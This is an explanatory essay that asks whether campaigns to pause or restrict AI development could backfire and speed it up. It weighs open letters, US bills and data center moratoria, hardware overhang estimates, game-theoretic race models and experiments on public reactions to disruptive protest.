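# Do campaigns to slow AI development provoke a backlash that speeds it up?

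## What the backlash claim says and how it could be tested

Since 2023, a growing number of scientists, advocacy groups and politicians have asked AI companies to slow or stop part of their work, or asked governments to make them do so. A restraint campaign is organised advocacy to slow, limit or stop a technology. Many critics of these campaigns think AI is safe enough, or too valuable to delay. Another objection, made partly by people who fear AI themselves, is that campaigning may backfire and make AI develop faster than if nobody had campaigned. This backlash claim is about cause and effect, so a person can accept or reject it without first deciding how dangerous AI is.

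### What the campaigns have asked for

The first big demand for a pause came on 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. (Here, "pause" and "moratorium" both mean a temporary or open-ended halt on a defined activity.) They said they did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and they expected labs and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May 2023, about six weeks after its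 release, and has 31,810 now.

The institute's next large campaign went much further. On 22 October 2025, it released a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed "safely and controllably" (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). More than 134,000 people have signed. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. By the definition of a moratorium above, it is one, with conditions in place of an end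 date. Russell may have resisted the word because he expected it to put people off.

Proposals for laws on the largest models have changed a lot in a short time. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found state and foreign rules converging on a fairly light requirement that developers write and publish a safety framework, a document on how they will handle dangerous capabilities. The bills before the US Congress in December 2026 are stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious ones, all of which would let the government block a dangerous model. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal agency enforce limits on how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow. None of the three is law.

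The fourth kind of demand concerns data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. In December 2025 the environmental group Food & Water Watch organised a letter in which more than 230 groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers (*230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers*, 2025). By June 2026 more than 520 groups had signed a second letter. Between those dates, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose such a moratorium. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, put the number of local moratoria already in force at over 100.

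Sanders openly presented the federal bill as a way to slow AI down, but the local bans mostly have other motives. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, described city officials worried about electricity, water and noise. These bans still count as restraints because they restrict AI's supply of computing power whatever the motive, but they are much weaker evidence of how people react to warnings about AI risk.

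By September 2026, calls to slow AI development were also coming from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace within hours.

### From campaign to faster development

According to the backlash claim, campaigners' warnings that AI is dangerous, or their demands for restraint, prompt someone to do more than they otherwise would have, and this speeds up AI development. People who make the argument usually have one of three reactions in mind.

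Countermobilization means that people or firms organise, spend or vote against a campaign because of it. An AI company that had ignored politics might start hiring lobbyists, funding candidates or pressing Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws. This speeds up AI only if the company goes beyond defeating the campaign and removes rules that were already slowing it down, or wins subsidies, electricity or permits it would not otherwise have had.

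Racing means that developers or states go faster, or take fewer precautions, because they fear a rival will get there first. A campaign could encourage this in two ways. Some defence ministers who are warned that AI may soon be powerful enough to end civilisation will mainly hear that it may soon be very powerful. And a halt that binds only some developers gives the rest a chance to overtake them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, and Amodei made a similar offer in February. Such statements show why nobody wants to stop alone, but they are no evidence on whether a public demand to stop makes the rivalry worse.

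Consolidation means that a market ends up with fewer, larger firms. Audits and compliance lawyers cost a giant company little relative to its revenue but may put a start-up out of business, so strict rules could leave the biggest developers in a stronger position. The effect on speed is unclear. Fewer competitors might race less, or the survivors might have more money to spend on bigger models. Anyone who dislikes concentrated power has reason to worry about consolidation, but showing that it speeds up AI development takes a further argument that large firms build faster.

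Here, a backlash is a reaction against a restraint campaign or a rule. It becomes a countermovement if it develops into a lasting, organised movement whose purpose is to oppose the original one. A company's one-off spending in a single election is only countermobilization.

News reports in 2026 mostly use "backlash" to mean public opposition to AI, and so support for restraint, which is close to the opposite of what the backlash claim describes. Greenwood's "midterm backlash" consists of voters and city councils turning against data centers, and Fox Business' *Voters reject data center expansion across US* (2026) describes the AI industry as facing a "growing backlash" in the same sense. Counting 2026 headlines that contain "AI backlash" as evidence that campaigns backfire would therefore misread most of them.

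### Failure, lost ground and acceleration

Suppose that, with no campaign at all, some level of AI capability would arrive in 36 months.

The campaign may fail without provoking a backlash, in which case the capability still arrives in month 36. In September 2026 Congress had several AI measures in front of it, including a Sanders bill to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators in both parties expected none of them to advance. Senator Rick Scott's reason was that Congress had not finished its budget or its work on election security, and it would have had that work to do even without any lobbying by the AI industry.

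The campaign may also lose political ground. The CSIS analysts recalled a period when OpenAI itself argued for licensing powerful models and governments gathered for a summit on AI safety. The US federal government later began actively opposing state attempts to regulate such models. This left restraint advocates worse off, but it is much harder to say whether their own campaigning caused the change, and harder still to say whether the change affected the arrival date. The effect on the date depends on what they lost. Repealing a duty to publish a safety framework might save a developer some staff time, while losing a licensing law that would have let regulators hold back a model for a year could have a much larger effect.

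Only the third case, in which the capability arrives in, say, month 34, is acceleration. The comparison is with what would have happened without the campaign. Faster AI progress this year than last doesn't show acceleration in this sense, because it might have happened anyway. Nor does the defeat of a bill, even if opponents spent heavily to defeat it, because developers are then where they would have been if nobody had written the bill.

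### Asking for a rule and getting one

The 2023 letter was not binding, so if it had any effect on AI development, it worked through attention, persuasion or alarm. The news site The Decoder later judged that it had no effect on the industry's pace. The moratorium in Edmond, Oklahoma, is binding. Until 30 June 2027, the city will not accept the applications developers need to build or expand data centers there. Binding rules can have side effects that demands cannot. One is displacement, where the restricted activity moves to another place, firm or method. For example, a developer that Edmond turns away might build in the next county. Another is overhang, the unused hardware or knowledge that builds up during a pause and allows a jump when the pause ends.

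Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez evidently had displacement in mind, since their bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards.

Anticipatory acceleration falls between the two. It means doing more of something now because a limit may come later, and it needs only a credible prospect of a rule. For example, Hashim and colleagues pointed out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which a developer could spend training as many large models as it could afford. The government's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, which would limit this somewhat. If the bill looked likely to pass and then failed, developers could rush to train models without any limits ever taking effect.

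The distinction matters when using evidence from other technologies. A study of what happened after a ban took effect helps show whether the ban was wise, but it is only indirect evidence about whether people should hold rallies for one.

### A rough calculation

Even a campaign that risks a backlash may be worth running if it has some chance of a long delay. A simple formula puts the two together:

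net delay = (chance of a restraint × months gained) − (chance of a backlash × months lost)

Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of winning a restraint that delays AI by 24 months, and a 50% chance of provoking a backlash that speeds AI up by 2 months. These numbers, like all those in the table, are illustrative, not estimates. The expected delay from the restraint is 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months and the expected speedup from the backlash is 0.5 × 2 = 1 month, so the campaign delays AI by 0.2 months on average, or about six days, even though a backlash is ten times as likely as success.

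| What changes | Expected gain (months) | Expected loss (months) | Net delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting case) | 5% × 24 = 1.2 | 50% × 2 = 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Chance of a restraint falls to 4% | 4% × 24 = 0.96 | 50% × 2 = 1.0 | −0.04 |
| Backlash costs 3 months | 5% × 24 = 1.2 | 50% × 3 = 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Overhang wipes out 10 of the 24 months | 5% × 14 = 0.7 | 50% × 2 = 1.0 | −0.3 |
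| Backlash beats the campaign but speeds nothing up | 5% × 24 = 1.2 | 50% × 0 = 0 | +1.2 |

Changing the chance of success by a single percentage point can change whether a campaign is expected to slow AI development or speed it up, and nobody can estimate that chance to within a percentage point. So the formula can't settle whether to campaign, but it does help identify where people disagree. People who warn about backlash tend to argue that one is likely, which concerns the 50% figure. Judging from the last row, that figure often seems to matter less than the number of months lost. Even a certain backlash would not speed up AI development if all it did was defeat the campaign. People who warn about backlash therefore need to argue that the months lost would be well above zero.

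The formula also counts only months, not precautions, so a race in which developers skipped their safety tests but finished on the original date would score zero. And it treats all months as equal, though a delay just before a dangerous system arrives may matter far more than the same delay years earlier.

### Why the months lost are hard to measure

AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to move fast, and governments already want to stay ahead of each other. If a company doubles its spending on computers the year after an open letter, the letter is one of several possible explanations, and probably not the main one. Researchers can't observe how the industry would have developed without the campaigns.

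The timing of campaigns is also misleading evidence, because campaigners respond to fast progress. They wrote the 2023 letter days after an unusually capable model came out, when rapid progress was already likely to continue. Campaigns and fast progress will therefore tend to appear together even if campaigning has no effect on speed.

Asking the people who reacted is not a reliable test either. An industry lobbyist who wants to get rid of a state law has reason to blame extremists for the fight, and a politician who already favours fast development can point to alarmists as a justification. When Amodei and the others called for a slowdown, President Trump complained of "very negative forces" raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. His remark shows that the warnings annoyed him, but his annoyance would count as acceleration only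 if it changed a decision he made about chips, permits or money.

Better evidence would be documents showing that a company or ministry adopted a faster plan because of a campaign and not because of a competitor's new model. Comparing places can help test the effects of rules, since some cities ban data centers and similar ones do not. It helps much less with campaigning, because an open letter reaches everyone at once. Experiments can show whether a protest or a frightening message turns people against restraint, but a change in survey answers does not show that a developer would start a larger training run.

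## Arguments and models of how a pause could speed AI up

Because better evidence is lacking, much of the case for the backlash claim rests on reasoning about what would probably happen and on mathematical models of races. Nearly all of these arguments and models concern a pause that governments have already imposed. The exception is the argument that warnings about AI draw attention to how valuable it is, which applies even if no government ever acts.

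### Nora Belrose's case

In September 2023, during a week-long online debate about pausing AI, Nora Belrose (2023) asked readers of *AI pause will likely backfire* to consider the pause that existing governments would probably adopt if campaigners succeeded, rather than the one readers would design themselves. Belrose, an AI researcher, thinks alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) is going well, so she sees less to gain from extra time than most people in the debate did. But this was one of several objections, and she meant each to count against a pause independently of the others.

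The pause Belrose considers realistic would cover only some countries. Every country able to build powerful AI could gain wealth and military strength by staying out of an agreement, or by signing it and carrying on in secret. Governments outside it would also have a new reason to invest, because they could overtake the countries that had stopped. She expected the least cautious researchers to join companies in those countries, perhaps working remotely from their old homes, while illegal labs inside the pausing countries rented computers abroad. This displacement would move the work towards people who take fewer precautions.

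Her realistic pause also leaves out hardware. Most proposals at the time, including the 2023 open letter, would have stopped companies from training larger models but not from designing better chips. Belrose thought a halt on chip design would be much harder to win, since GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs, have many other uses. So chips would keep improving during the pause. When it ended, developers could train much larger models for the same money, and capabilities would jump.

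She also expected the pause to end hastily, because politicians inside it would come under pressure to lift the limits as other countries caught up. A jump in AI capabilities worries her more than steady progress because researchers learn to control AI by trying their methods on each new model and fixing what goes wrong. After a big jump, they would have much less time to notice a problem.

Most of this argument is about danger rather than speed. Belrose assumed that AI would keep improving in the countries outside the pause at a "steady but somewhat reduced pace". If some countries stop and the rest slow down a little, AI as a whole falls behind where it would have been. Anyone who uses her scenario to argue that a pause makes AI arrive sooner must rely on the jump at the end, or suppose that foreign governments would invest far more than she assumed.

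### How large the jump would be

Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021 and would continue to do so. After a pause of *t* years, a dollar would then buy 2^(*t*/2.5) times as much computing power as at the start. This formula gives her figures of 16 times after ten years and 256 times after twenty. It gives only about 1.7 times after two years, and about 15% more after the six months that the open letter asked for.

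The size of an overhang depends on how many chips companies buy as well as how cheap chips become. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in October 2026 that quarterly sales of AI chips, measured by computing power, had been doubling roughly every nine months since 2024. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing at that pace throughout a pause, the overhang would be much bigger than cheaper chips alone would produce.

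| Length of pause | What a dollar buys (doubling every 2.5 years) | Total stock of AI chips (doubling every 9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 6.3 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | about 100 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | about 10,000 times |

The right-hand column is closer to a ceiling than a forecast. Companies buy chips because they expect to train and sell better models, and a pause would remove much of that incentive. The column's last two figures are unrealistic, since no industry could keep up that pace for a decade. The left-hand column is a better guide for a long pause, and its 16-fold jump is still large. A two-year pause that began in the middle of a building boom might leave developers with between 1.7 and about six times as much computing power, depending on how many chip orders survived. The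 data center moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would hold down the right-hand figures in the United States, but it would have little effect on the left-hand ones because chip designers would keep working.

A jump at the end of a pause, however large, doesn't by itself put AI ahead of where it would have been without one. Suppose that a developer's effective computing power depends on its budget, how much computing a dollar buys, and how efficiently its software uses that computing. During a ten-year pause that doesn't restrict hardware, a dollar comes to buy 16 times as much computing. The developer gets the whole increase at once when the pause ends, which brings its hardware to the level it would have reached by year ten without the pause. Its software is probably behind, because nobody could test ideas on large models. An overhang can therefore shrink the delay from a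 pause, perhaps to almost nothing, but a pause would speed AI up only if one of the three factors ended up higher than it would have been otherwise. That could happen if a foreign government started a huge programme in response, or if developers saved several years of budgets for one enormous training run.

Governments could also lift the limits gradually. Belrose's reply was that developers' legal supply of computing would still grow faster than normal during the phase-out, and the arithmetic bears her out. Suppose officials lift a ten-year pause over the following four years. By the end, a dollar buys about 49 times as much computing as it did at the start of the pause, and developers receive all of that growth in four years. This works out at about 2.6 times a year, against the usual 1.3. But 2.6 times a year is also roughly how fast chip sales have been growing with no pause at all, so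 a careful phase-out would resemble the recent boom more than an explosion. (This assumes flat budgets. If budgets rose as well, growth would be faster.)

Belrose also argued that progress is gradual by default because each extra unit of computing power improves a model less than the one before. If she is right, these diminishing returns would also make the jump from an overhang smaller.

### Replies from people who want a pause

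Pause advocates conceded much of this. In *What's in a Pause?*, his contribution to the same debate, David Manheim (2023) agreed that nobody could monitor or enforce an immediate temporary pause, and that a halt by one company or country would favour the least responsible developers. He wanted a multilateral agreement with an institution to run it. Governments would monitor large AI systems and sort future models into those they ban, those that need approval and those that anyone may release. They would relax the limits on a type of system once experts agreed that it was safe. These rules would avoid the sudden restart that causes the damage in Belrose's scenario.

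To get there, Manheim urged every country to immediately pass a law banning the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4 from 2025 unless an international body had reviewed it. No international body has that power today. So he and Belrose disagreed more about which pause a campaign is likely to produce than about which pauses are bad.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argued for an indefinite worldwide pause and named overhang as its one major potential harm. She meant the reverse of Belrose's overhang. If governments cap computing power but researchers keep finding more efficient ways to use it, the first large training run after they lift the cap could produce a much more capable system than anyone expects. To address this, she proposed raising the cap in scheduled steps and controlling chip production more tightly. She still thought that, on balance,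 a pause would give safety research more time.

Other advocates have since made hardware their main target. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that once somebody steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall them, and chips are the only physical thing left to control. A moratorium on better chips would remove most of the overhang Belrose describes, but her point that politicians would find it hard to pass would still apply.

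Belrose also conceded, in the comments under her essay, that a general slowdown was "a more reasonable position" than a moratorium and harder to argue against, since overhang would still be a problem but a less acute one. She supported rules that depend on tests for dangerous capabilities. Her argument is therefore much weaker against the SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of progress than against a halt like the one the open letter demanded.

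By spring 2026 the dispute had moved to the political question of which kind of pause campaigners would get. The policy writer Anton Leicht thought the most likely was a "second best" pause, which would bind only the United States. It would please voters who dislike data centers but leave out the export controls wanted by people worried about catastrophe. He also expected a pause to wreck the finances of the companies building today's models. Determined people would then look for other routes to advanced AI, perhaps in secret and perhaps under government control. This is one way a pause could do lasting damage without an overhang, but Leicht admitted he had not worked the argument out well.

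In *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a pause advocate responded to Leicht that US national security officials would fight a unilateral pause, so the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht replied that this would require a movement strong enough to beat everyone who opposes a pause, yet weak enough for officials to delay the pause for months or years while they negotiate. The advocate made a very similar objection to Leicht's fear, that it assumes campaigners are powerful enough to do damage but too weak to get what they ask for.

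The main proposal in Congress, the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, restricts exports, unlike the proposal Leicht feared. He answers that export controls are slow to set up and that people angry about AI for everyday reasons don't need them, so the clause could easily drop out of a bill before it becomes law. That seems plausible, given the motives behind most of the local bans.

### Warnings that advertise the prize

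Some people who hear how powerful AI may become will decide that nobody should build it, while others will decide that they should build it first. Even some people who want a pause make this argument. They worry most about governments, which can do more harm in a race than private companies can. They also point to AI laboratories that were founded because of their founders' worries about AI.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives several examples of people who think like the second group of listeners. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.) In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended that Congress fund a programme to develop AGI, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that year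 that the survival of the free world would be at stake. Both start from the idea that AGI would give its owner enormous power over everyone else, as do many warnings about AI.

Warnings about AI aren't necessarily what convinced governments that it could be powerful. Ministers can also learn this from AI companies' sales pitches. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that democracies need to reach AGI before authoritarian states do, and they can spread that message through their large companies. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. So the argument that warnings encourage governments to race is probably stronger for the earliest warnings, when hardly anyone in power was paying attention to AI, than for a protest held today.

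Attention can still grow, and a government that joins late might spend a great deal. Some pause supporters reply that new entrants would compete with the leading companies for the same researchers and chips, which might slow the leaders down. That could happen for a year or two while chips are scarce, but it seems unlikely to last once factories have expanded to meet the extra demand.

### What makes racers careless

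Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In it, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

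Suppose two teams know exactly how capable each other is, and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s* − 0.1, which would give it a score of about *s* − 0.1. If it lets the leader win, it scores *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s* is at most 0.1/*e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), that limit is 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.25, the limit rises to 0.4.

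More enmity between teams makes a race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, more information also increases the danger, because teams that know exactly where they stand cut their precautions more precisely than teams that have to guess. This is a problem for a pause, because inspectors who check that both sides have stopped may also show each side how far the other has got.

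*To Regulate or Not*, a 2020 paper by The Anh Han and co-authors, models when rules would improve an AI race. Developers in the model copy whoever is doing well, so reckless habits spread if reckless teams keep winning. Each developer either takes precautions, which is slower and costs more, or skips them and risks a setback or getting caught. If the race can be won soon, developers who skip precautions tend to win, and rules help when the risk is in a middle range. Above that range, developers take precautions without a rule, and below it, a rule mostly holds back something useful. In a long race, under some conditions, society would do better if developers took more risks than they choose to, so a safety rule would do harm. But that harm comes from delaying the technology's benefits, which is the opposite of acceleration.

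### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think a pause is hopeless often describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would be better off cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put this view into a table of scores, then made a revised table of their own. The scores below are for one state, and its rival faces the same choices.

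| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Usual view: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Usual view: race | 4 | 2 |
| Revised view: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Revised view: race | 3 | 1 |

In the usual view, a state does better by racing than by holding back, whatever its rival does. The revised view lowers the payoff when both states race, because racing raises the chance of war and of losing control of AI. It also lowers the payoff for a state that races alone, because that state may not get the lasting dominance it hopes for. Rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centers, and if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the state might lose control of it.

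Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly right, because a state now scores 3 against a cautious rival whether or not it races. But against a reckless rival it scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so a government unsure what its rival would do should still race on these numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say not to put much weight on the exact figures, though, and the stronger part of their case is that one state's choice affects the other's. A state that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary. In July 2025, they thought that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced models and researchers still moved freely between leading labs and countries. In that situation, a government that starts racing because it thinks a race is inevitable may cause one.

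Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) makes the case with an example that has no ties between outcomes. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. Suppose a country thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Its best choice also depends on how it values the outcomes in which people survive. Suppose, for illustration, that it values its own victory at 100, a shared future at 70, its rival's victory at 40 and extinction at 0.

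If the rival rushes and the country lets it win, the country can expect 40% × 40 = 16. If the country rushes and wins, it can expect 50% × 100 = 50, so it should rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 50, but holding back is worth 90% × 70 = 63, so the country should hold back too. Each side does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, and who will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other.

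The result depends on how much the country dislikes its rival. If it thinks the rival's victory is worth nothing and a shared future only 50, holding back is worth 90% × 50 = 45. That is less than the 50 it expects from rushing, so it will rush whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A government that doesn't believe in the extinction risk at all will also rush regardless. So a campaign that persuades officials the risk is real could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and public support for restraint might reassure a rival that the other side would really stop. Carlsmith lists backlash and polarisation among the ways that badly judged efforts at restraint could do harm, but his game includes neither.

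### When rival states would accept a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) presents the most developed model of a moratorium itself. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt. In the model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each either pause or race. Based on surveys of AI researchers, Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance that superintelligence escapes control if a state that raced wins. They assume no such risk if the winner paused.

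A state scores 1 for a safe win and 1 − *W* for a safe loss, where *W* is the winner's advantage. *W* runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. If control is lost, both states lose *C*, which can be greater than 1 because extinction may be much worse than victory is good. The last parameter, *σ*, is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When *σ* is small, a slight edge in capability nearly guarantees victory, and when it is large, luck matters more.

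By comparing expected scores, one can find the value of *C* at which a state prefers to pause if its rival is also pausing:

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *p* − 1

Here *p* is the rival's chance of winning if both states pause, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A second and higher threshold applies if the rival is racing. For two equally capable states, so that *p* is 50%, the formulas give these values:

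| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Pauses if rival pauses, when *C* is above | Pauses even if rival races, when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if loss of control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, which Roussel and colleagues call the Preemption world. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. In between, if both states are already pausing or both are already racing, they will continue. This is the stag hunt, which they call Trust.

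A smaller winner's advantage lowers the thresholds because a state that loses the race loses less. Uncertainty lowers them because racing ahead of a paused rival helps less when nobody knows how far away the finish is. Racing while an equally matched rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% when *σ* is 0.1, but only to 68% when *σ* is 0.2.

When the gap between the two states is large, the frontrunner may be willing to pause while the laggard is not. If *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1 and the frontrunner has a 95% chance of winning, it will pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard sees a rare chance to overtake and won't pause until *C* reaches about 3.9. This corresponds to the one-sided pause that Belrose, Manheim and Leicht all dislike.

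The model also clarifies the argument about advertising the prize. A warning that superintelligence could end civilisation raises a government's estimate of *C*, which makes a moratorium more attractive. But if the warning also persuades the government that superintelligence is coming soon and would let its owner dominate the world, it raises *W* and lowers *σ*. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that two equal states start with *C* at 0.5, *W* at 0.7 and *σ* at 0.2. The threshold for a mutual pause is then about 0.2, so they could sustain one. After an alarming campaign they put *C* at 1.5, but also *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1. The threshold is now 1.6, and they race. The example shows that a campaign can frighten a government and still make it less willing to stop. It also suggests that campaigners run less risk of this effect if they stress that nobody would control superintelligence, so that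 winning is worth little, than if they stress how powerful it would be.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control has been rising. They cite the 2023 open letter, polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the UK's AI safety summit that November, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is evidence about *C*, but they offer none on whether governments now also think that winning matters more. Some of it is also dated, because the US federal government has since started opposing state rules on powerful models.

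The assumption that a pause removes all the risk also favors pausing. Belrose thinks that safety research needs new models to study and would stagnate in a pause. If she is right, pausing would still carry some risk, and it would take a higher *C* to persuade states to do it. In the model, one of the two states still wins the race to superintelligence after a pause, but without the danger. Neither state loses anything from the delay, and neither can secretly cheat. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would leave less room for a moratorium.

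None of these models includes a campaign. The states or teams in them already hold their beliefs when they decide how fast to go, so the models can't show whether a protest changes those beliefs. The models also leave out companies that hire lobbyists because they feel threatened. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge part of this by noting that they treat a country as a single player. But a US governing party also has to think about the next election, and may do things that are bad for the country in the long run.

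In a model like this, a campaign can speed AI up only by pushing a state from pausing into racing. It can't make a state that is already racing go faster, because every racing state moves at the same speed.

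## Experiments on how people react to activists and calls for restraint

Experiments on the public, unlike the race models, can show whether campaigning changes people's minds. Researchers show people a protest, a court ruling or an alarming headline and then ask what they think. If campaigners annoy people enough to turn them against limits on AI, campaigning makes those limits less likely.

### The search for a backlash in public opinion

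Before the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, many commentators warned that moving too fast would enrage the public. Even Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal, publicly worried about this. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015) tested the idea in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*. They define an opinion backlash as a sharp and lasting turn in public opinion against a policy or group, set off by an event that threatens the status quo.

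*Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016), the researchers' own account of their work, describes an online experiment with 2,402 people. Each person was randomly assigned one of four invented news stories. The stories covered a state court legalising same-sex marriage, a state legislature doing so, a gay pride parade or, for comparison, gun control. People then reported how warmly they felt towards gay men and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them. The gay rights stories produced no backlash, even among evangelical Christians and people who believe strongly in social hierarchies, two groups that earlier research had suggested would react most.

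Because an invented story might be too weak to provoke anyone, the team surveyed a new sample in June 2013, just after the Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex couples in two cases on the same day. Opinion was practically the same as before.

This is good evidence against a large, immediate backlash but weaker evidence about a slow one. Americans' support for same-sex marriage had been growing for years, and a cause that is already gaining support may be harder to damage. The experiment also mostly tested how people react when a movement wins. Only the parade story resembles campaigning, and a parade is a mild form of it.

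### What disruptive protest does to a cause

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on extreme protest, defined as protest that people see as harmful, highly disruptive or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology site Psyciencia. Participants judged movements such as animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump activism, whose members blocked highways or vandalised property in some versions and used milder methods in others. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used extreme methods, and in five they also supported its central cause less.

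People were not much more forgiving of activists who shared their politics. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer works, conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of protesters who held up traffic to stop Trump supporters reaching a rally. The team also surveyed 121 activists and found that all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action. The activists tended to believe that such action would win the public over.

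A movement usually contains several groups, and one group's bad behaviour may make another look reasonable. The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's more extreme groups on support for its moderate ones. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), the sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations to seven US civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and concluded that radicals had helped the moderates. It is hard to tell from donations whether radical tactics came before the moderates' gains, because a group may turn to such tactics when its moderate rivals are already winning attention and money.

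Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether a radical group can raise support for a moderate one in the same movement. They ran two experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and threw animal blood over delivery trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group. The other experiment had the same design but used climate groups.

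People supported the peaceful group more if they had just read about the violent one. Its average support was 5.25 instead of 5.01 in the first experiment, and 73.2 instead of 69.3 in the second, which used a different scale. Both differences are about 0.14 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small. The animal rights group that used radical tactics lost about half a standard deviation of support. Attitudes to eating meat and to climate policy did not change.

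Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that their design favoured this result, because participants encountered the two groups within minutes of each other. An experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French people contradicts the result. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* compared a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. A more moderate climate group did not benefit from the extreme protests. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group behind it, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

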